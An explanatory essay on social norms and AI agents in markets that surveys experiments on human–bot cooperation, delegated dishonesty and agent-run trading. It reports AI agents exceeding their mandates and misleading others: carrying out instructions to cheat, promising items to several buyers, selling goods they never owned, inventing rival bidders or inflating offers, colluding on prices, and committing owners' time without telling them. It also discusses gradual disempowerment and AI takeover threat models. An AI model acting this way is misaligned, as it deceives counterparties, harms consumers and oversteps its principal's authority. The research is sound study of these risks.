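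The bakery illustrates how a norm differs from a habit and a convention. A customer who comes at eight every morning has a habit, and would keep it even if everyone else came at nine. Forming the line to the left of the door is a convention, because each customer wants to stand where the others stand, and anyone who stands on the right mainly hurts themselves by losing their place.

Not jumping a queue is a social norm. A customer who jumps the queue gains by it, while everyone behind waits longer. Expecting the others to queue isn't enough to restrain that customer, since an orderly line is the easiest kind to jump. The customer must also believe that the others would think jumping it was wrong. Moral norms are different because people see them as binding whatever others do. "Everyone else was doing it" is a fair excuse for pushing in after a queue has collapsed, but it doesn't excuse hitting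 someone.

Bicchieri notes that many studies find no link between what people personally consider right and what they do, while their beliefs about what their group considers right predict behaviour more reliably. A group can even keep up a norm that most of its members secretly dislike, because each member takes the others' compliance as a sign of approval.

### Can an agent meet the conditions?

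Suppose concert tickets go on sale through an online waiting room, and a buyer can jump ahead by opening 50 sessions at once. A buyer's AI agent could in effect form an empirical expectation if it had data on how many others were doing this. It could probably form a normative expectation too, because developers train language models on huge amounts of human writing, including many complaints about queue-jumpers.

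The conditional preference is harder to establish. An agent follows a social norm in Bicchieri's sense only if its choice depends on what it expects others to do and think. An agent whose developer has forbidden multiple sessions will open only one, and an agent built to get tickets by any means may open 50, but neither is following a social norm if it would do the same whatever other buyers did or thought. Researchers could test an agent by separately changing what it learns about other buyers' conduct and about their opinions, then checking whether its behaviour changes. They would have to test people in much the same way, since nobody can observe a preference directly.

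The other buyers' empirical expectations depend on what the agent does, not on whether it believes anything. Suppose 40 of 100 buyers are agents, and each person will stick to one session as long as they think at least 60 buyers are doing so. If all the agents comply, only 20 of the 60 people have to. If none of the agents do, all 60 people must, and a single cheat among them is enough to undermine the norm. Agents that comply unconditionally could therefore make a norm sturdier than it would be among people alone, because a rumour of cheating wouldn't lead them to cheat too.

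This supports a functional view, in which an agent only has to behave in a stable and predictable way. We already rely on companies to pay their bills without asking whether they can feel shame.

The objection is that norms also need somebody to blame. Bicchieri describes guilt and shame as internal sanctions, which can keep people honest when nobody is watching. No one can count on an agent to feel either, and rebuking it is pointless unless the rebuke changes what it does next. The comparison with companies is also weaker than it looks, because companies have managers who can feel shame and be held responsible. An agent's principal could fill that role, but one who asked only for tickets, and never mentioned 50 sessions, may feel innocent and have a plausible excuse.

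The functional view also covers only what people can expect from agents, not what people think they owe agents. Even if an agent waits its turn, people may not think it wrong to push in front of it.

### How people treat machines

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), had 698 people play at least 50 rounds. About half played with another person and half with S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. They told roughly half of each group the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect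 of being told it was a person or a program.

Participants cooperated 46% of the time with the program and 41% with people. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot, which cancelled the program's advantage. This drop was too small to be reliable in the first round, but it was clear by the second and lasted for the rest of the game. Participants probably earned less as a result, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more.

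People's defections also made the program, S++, less cooperative. S++ keeps a target for its own earnings, which starts at the level mutual cooperation would bring. The target fell as people defected, and fell further when they knew they were playing a bot. As the target falls, S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) found that people cooperate less with AI agents because they are willing to exploit them, not because they expect to be cheated. According to an abstract published by the research funder NOMIS Foundation, participants in nine experiments played games of this kind with either a person or an AI agent. They predicted that the AI would be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less, and did so only when they stood to gain. They felt guilty about exploiting people but not about exploiting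 AI. In Bicchieri's terms, they had the empirical expectation but seem to have lacked the normative one.

In LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher and the study's senior author, argued that people who realise a robot will cooperate no matter what will use it for their own ends. She warned that if no driver lets self-driving cars into the traffic, those cars will form their own jams at the side. If she is right, the predictability that the functional view values also makes machines easy to exploit. But this can't be the whole explanation, because S++ punished prolonged defection, and people who knew it was a bot still cooperated with it less after dozens of rounds.

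These results do not hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play either a single-round prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, and compared them with 604 Americans from the earlier research. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose. The second player can then take 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and nothing for the first. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people, and felt bad only about exploiting people. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both, and felt much the same about exploiting either.

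Karpus and colleagues had expected people in Japan to exploit AI at least somewhat. They didn't test whether religious traditions in which objects can have souls explain the result. They also cite a survey of 50 studies suggesting that people in Japan view robots less positively than people in several Western countries do. They collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

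### Could people come to feel they owe agents something?

If people cooperate less with agents because a normative expectation is missing, they might treat agents better once they believed that others disapproved of cheating them. Research from 2023 by Makovi and colleagues, cited in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026), gives this some support. It found that trust in groups of people and machines depends on whether members perceive a consensus about cooperating. It did not show that announcing a consensus would restore the cooperation that bots lose when people know they are bots.

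Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They told another 190 participants that, according to the data, people are better off if they treat the bot as if it were human. These participants behaved just like those who knew they were playing a bot but hadn't seen the message. But the message appealed to self-interest and didn't suggest that anyone would think badly of a person who cheated a bot, so we can infer little from its failure about whether a message about other people's opinions would work.

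In 2025 experiments, also by Makovi and colleagues, rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against partners they assumed to be machines. This suggests that ordinary sanctions could protect agents even if people never feel guilty about cheating them.

People might also treat an agent better if they thought of the person behind it. Karpus and colleagues told participants that their AI partner was being developed to reason like a human, so they could easily have thought that exploiting it hurt nobody. But an agent that orders boxes spends somebody's money. An experiment that varied only whether participants knew who would bear the loss could show how much of the exploitation depends on forgetting that person.

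### What people think an agent should do for its principal

Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, measured something close to Bicchieri's normative expectations. They asked participants how socially appropriate various choices were and paid a bonus to those whose answers matched the most common one. This gave participants a reason to report what they thought others believed, even if they disagreed.

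In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated 11 ways of dividing £10 in a dictator game, in which one player decides and the other has no say, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). Half the participants rated divisions made by a person, and the rest rated divisions made by a large language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

An equal split scored highest in both groups. But when the model made the decision, participants gave lower ratings to eight of the 11 divisions, those that gave the other player between nothing and £7. The differences were modest, at 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale where neighbouring answers were 0.67 apart. Even the equal split scored 0.20 lower, so participants may have disapproved partly of handing the decision to a machine at all. But the ratings didn't clearly differ when the model gave away £8 or more.

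The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. A player who rejects an unfair offer therefore gives up their own share to punish the proposer. The researchers asked 1,505 Americans how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer.

Participants gave similar ratings whether a person rejected an offer or a model did so on a person's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness. That is encouraging for proposals to let agents penalise breaches, but the experiment only covered rejections by or for the player whom the offer would have shortchanged. It doesn't show that people would accept third-party punishment by a machine, such as an agent boycotting a supplier that hasn't paid a debt to somebody else.

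Niszczota and Antoniou expected participants to be more willing to see a stingy offer rejected if a model had made it, but found no difference. Participants did find it more appropriate to reject offers of more than half the money if a model had made them. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people think a model shouldn't give away too much of its principal's money. If so, rejection is an odd remedy, because when a model offers £8 of £10, rejecting the offer also costs the principal the remaining £2.

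What people say is appropriate may also differ from what they do. In a 2025 study by Borthakur and colleagues, which Niszczota and Antoniou discuss, people playing the ultimatum game were more likely to reject low offers when AI made them, and less likely to reject generous ones. The game was repeated, while the ratings concerned a single round, which may partly explain why the ratings and the behavior conflict. For now, the ratings are better evidence of what people would say about an agent's conduct than of how they would respond to it.

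### Telling a machine to cheat

A norm of honest dealing also depends on what principals ask their agents to do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a game in which participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one cent for each point reported. A participant who rolled a 2 could report a 6 and earn four cents more. The 597 participants either reported their rolls themselves or had a machine report them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed the machine.

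| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty varied with the type of instruction in almost the same way.

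Köbis and colleagues think people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine, like the principal who asked only for concert tickets.

The 15% figure probably overstates the danger for ordinary shopping agents, because people instruct them in words. When 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same as when participants had to set a rule for each roll. They also asked for no more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% of their income on average, slightly less than the 85% they wanted human agents to declare.

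Human and machine agents differed much more when told to cheat as much as possible. Human agents fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models fully carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. A dishonest principal used to need a human accomplice, who might refuse because of what other people would think.

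Developers can restore some of this resistance. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions worked best, while general reminders about fairness and integrity worked less well. Explicit bans are hard to use widely because somebody has to foresee each way of cheating. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all well behind those in use now, so their compliance rates are out of date. The findings about how people give instructions should last longer, since they don't depend on which model receives the instructions.

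### Do people carry these habits over to one another?

People who get used to dealing with agents might start to treat one another differently. The most direct evidence is a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues, described by Yasseri and colleagues. Pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to coordinate over repeated rounds. When the vehicles had automated steering assistance, drivers were less likely to return each other's concessions, and the effect persisted after the researchers turned the assistance off. The assistance seems to have removed chances for the drivers to build a habit of giving way.

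That experiment involved a driving aid rather than an agent people traded with, and it can't show whether the effect would last for months. Gu and colleagues (2026) make a broader claim that habits people acquire with chatbots may carry over into their dealings with other people, which they call "norm leakage", and that flattering chatbots may make this worse. This is still conjecture. Yasseri and colleagues point out that even confirmed carryover wouldn't amount to a new social norm, which also requires shared expectations and reinforcement over many encounters. To find out whether a norm was forming, researchers would have to follow the same people for a long time and ask what they think others expect of them.

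The Americans who exploited AI without guilt still felt guilty about exploiting people, which is also some reason to doubt that bad habits will spread. They seem to have kept separate standards for the two. But separate standards protect people only if others can tell them apart from machines. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told 180 participants that their human partner was a bot, and these participants cooperated less than those who knew they were playing with a person. As agents become common in trade, people who deal by message may increasingly be mistaken for software and receive less cooperation as a result.

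## What happens to fair dealing when agents bargain for people?

When two people each send an AI agent to haggle, neither watches the bargaining, and both may learn only the final price. Fair dealing usually means not only obeying the law but also keeping one's word, not taking advantage of someone who plainly doesn't know what a thing is worth, and leaving the other side some gain from the deal. Several recent experiments in which agents trade with each other give some idea of which of these norms survive.

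### A market run by agents

In December 2025, Anthropic let agents running on its Claude models trade its employees' belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

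Anthropic also ran three simulated markets with the same people and goods. In the real market and one of the simulated ones, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

People represented by Opus did better than those represented by Haiku, completing about two more deals each in the mixed markets. When Opus sold an item in one mixed market and Haiku sold it in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. One person's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

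Anthropic estimates that, across all four markets, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling an item and paid $2.45 less when buying one. Someone who sold ten items and bought ten through Haiku would be about $51 worse off than with Opus, on trades worth roughly $400 at the average price. Some of that difference may come from Opus finding better opportunities rather than bargaining better.

### Losing without noticing

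The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

Before participants answered, Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets but didn't tell them which model had acted for them. The explanation in *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026), that people could see the deal they got but not the deal they might have got, therefore fits ordinary markets better than this experiment. Participants may have noticed the price differences and not cared, since a few dollars matter little to someone clearing out a cupboard. The average rating could also hide some resentment, because deals that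 seemed unfair to one side cancel out deals that seemed unfair to the other. The evidence that people with Haiku lost money is stronger than the evidence that they were unaware of it.

A poor price doesn't mean anyone broke a norm, since bad hagglers have always paid more. But the result shows how easily a real breach could go unnoticed. If a seller's agent invents a rival bidder and gets an extra $2 from every buyer, buyers who think their deals were fair won't complain or warn others. In the earlier deterrence model, p is then close to zero, so it makes almost no difference how many people would have been willing to punish the seller.

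A person selling face to face can see that the buyer is a beginner, and may feel ashamed to take advantage. Someone who sells through an agent may never find out that the buyer is a beginner. Anthropic found the price gap only by comparing 782 deals, some of them simulated. A marketplace could run a similar comparison on its own records, but an individual customer couldn't.

### What an owner's instructions change

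One participant in Project Deal wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", while another told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no clear effect on how many items people sold or on the prices they paid. Sellers who gave such instructions received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set. Instructions did change the agents' manner. At its owner's request, one agent bargained as a cowboy down on his luck.

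Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes. An agent typically put about 27 of the 45 possible pairs of books (61%) in the same order as its owner, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing.

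Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and says the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their owners, not because they traded badly. That makes unfair treatment harder to recognise. Someone who ends up with a dull book can't easily tell whether their agent misunderstood their taste, bargained poorly or believed another agent's exaggerated description.

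Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. If this holds in larger markets, companies that develop agents will have more influence over how hard they bargain than the people who use them will. An owner who asks an agent to leave some of the gains to the other side may only make it more polite.

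### Promises and lies

Instructions have a much larger effect when they ask for cheating. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand marketplace where 100 agents traded goods taken from real eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, the researchers put a new model in charge of 20 of the agents and ran the market for another week. They tested five models this way.

Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. A seller might agree to sell a phone for $200, then accept $210 from somebody else. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so some of these broken promises may have come from poor record-keeping rather than attempts to get a higher price, though a buyer goes without the phone either way. Every model promised items to multiple buyers more often when it had sales targets and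 deadlines.

Wang and colleagues also instructed agents to exploit other traders. The share of sellers' agreed deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%, and reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things they had never owned. The agents could rate and report each other, but a week may be too short for a bad reputation to reduce a seller's income.

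These results don't contradict Project Deal. An instruction to haggle harder can't give a model the skill to do it, but any model can already advertise a phone that doesn't exist.

Owners may also make their agents less honest without meaning to. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had only a written description of their user's wishes with agents that could consult the user during the negotiation. They tested eight models in seven bargaining games, with another model playing the user. Agents that could consult the user earned 13.7% more on average, but their misconduct towards the other side roughly doubled.

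One agent threatened to turn to other buyers, although the game had none. Another said that the other side had raised its offer by $1,000, when the increase was only $200, from $10,800 to $11,000. Some of these false statements were probably mistakes, but they still mislead the other side. Misconduct remained higher even when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you", although the extra earnings disappeared.

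Pan and colleagues found no correlation between misconduct and earnings. If that is right, developers could train agents to stop misleading the other side without making them worse negotiators, and a customer would have no reason to prefer a dishonest agent. But customers who look only at their agent's results wouldn't learn that it had misled anyone.

### Courtesy, and restraint that costs money

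Agents still extend some courtesies, but they may do so by promising their principals' time or effort. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over which of two employees should take on an extra task. One agent turned the task down for its employee and then promised that she would send her colleague some notes on Monday. Another recognised that it was making a commitment for its employee but judged it "modest, within reason". A person might make the same promise, but would know about it and could keep it.

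Politeness may also last because it helps agents negotiate. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that "warmer" agents got better outcomes in an international competition between AI negotiators.

It is harder to find agents giving up money to treat the other side fairly. In Project Deal, the average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. These averages cover different items, but they don't suggest that Opus held back against a weaker opponent. As far as Anthropic's description shows, the agents weren't told which model they faced, so Opus may not have known it had an advantage.

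A proper test would give a buyer's agent clear evidence that a seller had mispriced something, such as a $500 camera listed at $50, and see whether the agent mentioned it. Neither Project Deal nor BazaarBench's list of safety failures covers this. Project Deal is also a poor guide to whether people will honour deals their agents make with strangers, because its participants were colleagues who had agreed beforehand to exchange the goods.

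### The first offer and the going price

Agents can also undermine fair dealing by how they choose between sellers. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation of a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents, studied manipulation and a bias towards the first offer. If an agent takes the first acceptable offer, a plumber whose agent quotes $200 within a second beats one whose agent quotes $150 a few seconds later. Businesses then have more reason to answer quickly than to offer good value. BazaarBench tested later models, but its six types of failure don't include this bias, so it doesn't show whether those models still have it.

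*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) discusses one remedy, collecting offers and settling them together at fixed times. The American food-bank network Feeding America uses a similar system of daily sealed bids, which lets food banks compete even if they have no staff to watch auctions.

Sellers' agents may also keep prices high without anyone telling them to. Baronchelli describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple algorithms consistently learned to charge more than competition would allow, even though they couldn't communicate. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with agents built on language models. Small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose.

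Agents can keep prices high without an agreement. For example, two sellers split 100 customers a day evenly, and each item costs them $10. If both charge $20, each earns $500 a day. If one cuts its price to $18 and wins every customer, it earns $800 that day. But if its rival matches the cut the next morning, both earn only $400 a day from then on. The first seller has gained $300 once and now loses $100 a day, so it is worse off after the third day of matched prices. Two agents that learn this will leave their prices at $20.

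The threat of a matching price cut works like the boycott in Hadfield and Weingast's model, except that it enforces a norm that hurts customers, the norm against cutting prices. The Chicago brokers who steered profitable orders to one another also upheld norms that hurt customers, but they did so knowingly. When agents set the prices, a buyer who suspects they are too high may find that nobody at either company ever discussed them.

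More recent models can collude too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion in experiments on groups of Claude agents. Knudsen (2026) writes in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that the tests led to cooperation on prices.

### When two fair agents cannot agree

People sometimes punish sellers for prices they think are unfair. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, cites a field experiment on customers who had recently paid full price for an item the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts ordered 14.8% less over the next 28 months, and the firm's most valuable customers reacted most strongly. The customers could punish the firm because they saw the lower price they might have paid.

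An owner could build a similar norm into an agent by telling it to accept only fair prices. Xie's model shows that this can prevent trade even when both sides have the same idea of fairness. Suppose both sides think the buyer should pay at most 80% of what an item is worth. The seller's agent estimates its value at $100, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent has different information and estimates $90, so it will pay no more than $72. The deal falls through, even though the seller might have been happy with $60.

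In general, if the seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of the value and the buyer demands a share σ, they can trade only when

(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate

When the shares are equal, any deal fails if the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. If each side is equally likely to have the higher estimate, the two rules block half of all deals. This can happen even if neither agent has made an error, as *When Trade Produces Knowledge* (2026) points out in a related model.

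The two sides disagree about the item's value, so evidence about that value can help here, but proof that the seller followed its rule doesn't. If the seller's agent shows why it estimated $100, and the buyer's agent raises its own estimate to match, the buyer will pay up to $80 and the deal will go through. People often do this without thinking when they explain why they are asking so much.

The refusal can also damage later deals. In Xie's model, an offer above the buyer's limit harms the relationship even if the buyer rejects it, provided the buyer can tell who made it. This deters sellers from trying to exploit a buyer, but an honest seller who made the $80 offer, which was $8 over the limit, would suffer the same penalty as a greedy one. Xie also predicts that owners who can't check what the other side is doing will give their agents stricter rules, which leaves less room for compromise.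 The model is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often such deadlocks occur in real markets.

### Agents that read the small print

Agents could also make markets fairer by noticing abuses that people miss. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* notes that they can track price histories, read dense terms of service and summarise thousands of reviews. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add that agents could draw on experience from millions of transactions. This would help people with things they rarely do, such as buying a house or planning a wedding, where they have to deal with professionals who handle them every day.

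Suppose a contract has a one in ten chance of hiding a $30 renewal fee. Reading it takes an hour and saves a customer $3 on average, which isn't worth their time, so sellers can hide the fee fairly safely. An agent can read the contract for almost nothing. If agents act for 70% of customers and all of them reject a contract with the fee, the seller loses 70% of its sales. A boycott by the same customers would do as much damage, but here each agent is only protecting its own customer, and nobody has to make a sacrifice to punish the seller.

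This could make agents better than people at enforcing norms that protect the buyer, but it doesn't help enforce norms that protect others, such as the haulier the packaging supplier refused to pay.

Sellers will probably adapt too. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make searching easier but warn of new problems, including sellers who make their prices harder to compare. A retailer that controls a shopping agent can also make it favour the retailer's own products, and The Regulatory Review warns that customers may find this bias much harder to detect than a salesperson's. Customers could give the same shopping list to a competitor's agent and compare the results, much as Anthropic compared Opus with Haiku, but they would first need a reason to suspect their own agent was serving them poorly.

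## Who changes the norms when people take part in fewer exchanges?

People change norms through the same everyday dealings that keep norms in force. Suppose large firms in some trade have always paid small suppliers after 90 days. A few start paying after 30 and say publicly that it is wrong to make a small firm wait three months. Other firms argue about it, some follow, and suppliers start complaining about those that still take 90 days. In Bicchieri's terms, both the empirical and the normative expectations have changed, so a firm that pays after 90 days now breaks the norm. If agents handle the invoices, it is less clear who would start such a change.

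### How many people it takes

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) measured how large a minority must be to overturn a convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs, saw the same picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates, who always used the same alternative name, whatever their partners did.

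In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the others, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

A quarter of a group can win over the rest partly through chance. Suppose each person uses whichever name most of their last 12 partners used. If 25% of partners use a new name, there is about a 1.4% chance that most of a person's last 12 partners used it. If only 15% use it, the chance is about 0.07%. Each person who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else, so even rare switches can lead to more.

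Centola and colleagues stress that the threshold isn't always 25%. Earlier models put it as low as 10%, while studies of women in corporate leadership suggested 30% to 40%. People are more attached to real norms than to a name they have just agreed on. The researchers calculated that this stronger attachment would raise the threshold only slightly, but they didn't test this on people.

### Language models that agree on a letter

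Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar "naming game" with 24 AI agents:

1. Two agents, picked at random, each see ten letters in a random order, along with a record of their own last five turns.
2. Each agent chooses a letter without knowing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
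4. The game continues with another random pair.

The instructions didn't mention a wider group, but with three of the four models, all the agents were using the same letter within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

As groups, the agents favoured some letters over others, even when individual agents had shown no preference. In a version with only Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with no preference. But their reactions to failure favoured M. An agent that had failed to match with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Groups therefore tended to settle on M, and a developer who tested only agents with no history would not have predicted this.

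With Llama 3, a single committed agent in a group of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn one of these conventions. With the older Llama 2, committed agents had to make up as much as 67% of the group.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of the naming game. Ashery and colleagues answered, in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), that the strength and direction of the group bias vary between models, which is hard to explain by memorization alone. Bin Tareaf found that agents could also reach agreement faster because they had all seen the names in the same order. When he gave each agent its own order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models. Ashery and colleagues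 had shuffled their lists from the start. The dispute matters less for a market than for science, because nobody will have chosen the convention, whether it came from the agents' interactions or from their training data.

The thresholds from the naming game concern a convention about letters, so they are weak evidence about moral norms such as honesty or fair dealing. An agent in the game gains points by copying a committed minority, but a firm that copies an early payer gives up money. Early payers can change the norm only if somebody starts to penalise late ones, which the agents described earlier rarely did unprompted. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on groups of agents, which often treats similar behaviour as proof of a norm without checking for shared expectations.

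### When agents join a group of people

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents spent 40 rounds describing the same abstract shape to random partners. When agents made up an eighth of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in people-only groups. They were 23% less alike when agents made up a third of the group, and 15% less alike when agents made up half. At three-quarters, agreement was strong again, but the group described the shape the way agents did. Groups led by people described something like a sitting rabbit, while groups led by agents listed triangles and squares.

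The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did, so they acted rather like Centola's confederates, although nobody had told them to. A smaller model had much less influence. The experiment involved few agents (three in the group where they made up an eighth), and nobody had any stake in how to describe the shape. Still, it showed people adopting the agents' descriptions just because the agents were numerous and consistent.

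If agents carry out most exchanges, norms could become easier to change for whoever controls the agents. Campaigners who want a quarter of 1,000 buyers to pay within 30 days have to persuade 250 people. A developer whose model runs a quarter of the buyers' agents could make the same change with one update, and could bring back 90 days just as easily. Centola and colleagues saw a similar danger in governments and companies that plant people in online discussions.

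### Do institutions still need people?

People also change norms by refusing to take part. Workers strike, customers leave, and a clerk who is ashamed of the firm's payment terms may quietly pay a struggling supplier early. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Voting and consumer choice give people explicit control, but states also need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff, so both have had reasons to keep people reasonably content even where nobody could vote them out. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work, even if no AI system seizes power.

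The usual comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' work. Many have neglected their citizens despite great wealth. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people who lose influence in one area to lose it in others. People who matter less to the economy may have less political influence, and they may learn to accept this from a culture produced largely by AI.

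The most direct objection is that people still own and govern the machines. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson points out that the income AI systems generate goes to their owners if the systems don't earn wages, and that governments can tax the systems if they do. People would still decide which films and books to pay for, and officials would still hold formal power over the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability for agents, notes that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. An owner can rewrite an agent's instructions, and a court can order the owner to do so.

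Davidson thinks that if AI systems do what people want, a few owners and officials gaining power over everyone else is much more likely than all of humanity losing power. That seems right, but it is still bad news for ordinary people who hope to change a norm. The owner of a payment agent can tell it to pay in 30 days, but the clerk who might once have started that change no longer handles the invoices. Voters can still demand a law, but *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that as agents help make and apply law, the legal system may become so alien that people can no longer participate in it independently.

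Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. They include plenty of feedback that speeds up the process but hardly any that slows it, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organising. Jedlička expects serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. The objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

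People would have less to bargain with if AI no longer needed them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI's gains from trading with people fall to zero as its dependence on them ends. Law then protects people only while what the AI would lose without them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. If people need 10% and the AI would lose 4% without them, the law protects them only if the AI would lose more than 6% in a conflict. The same reasoning applies if a small group of people controls the AI, but everyone else then also depends on how much that group cares about them. The model concerns AI far more independent than a purchasing agent, but it explains why Kulveit and colleagues don't regard legal rights as enough.

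### Frozen norms and drifting norms

Agents could keep old norms in use after people's views have changed. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the pandemic and now accept. A model trained mostly on older text could still treat it as unprofessional. Likewise, an agent that learned from old contracts might keep offering 90-day payment terms, and suppliers who saw those terms everywhere would conclude they were still normal.

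Models also learn from what people write, and people pick up ideas from models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how this loop could entrench false beliefs and reduce the variety of people's values. Its simulations support the idea, but its evidence from real conversations is weaker, showing only that a drop in the variety of concepts users discussed coincided with the release of new model versions. In a simulation from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), values set by developers made subcultures less distinct even when their members had little influence on one another.

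The opposite danger is that agents change one another's norms without anybody intending it, though such drift can improve behaviour as well as damage it. In *Emergence World* (2026), agents running on Grok broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only among themselves, but in 0.4% when they lived in a mixed group where most agents rarely broke rules. Claude agents broke no rules among themselves and three in 8,168 actions in the mixed group, a difference small enough to be chance.

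Testing agents one at a time may not reveal a change in the group. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), researchers gave simulated people values from an international survey and had them talk to one another. Even on the stricter of two measures, only 1.9% of those running on GPT-4o and 6.4% of those on the least stable model changed their position, but the overall spread of values was still distorted.

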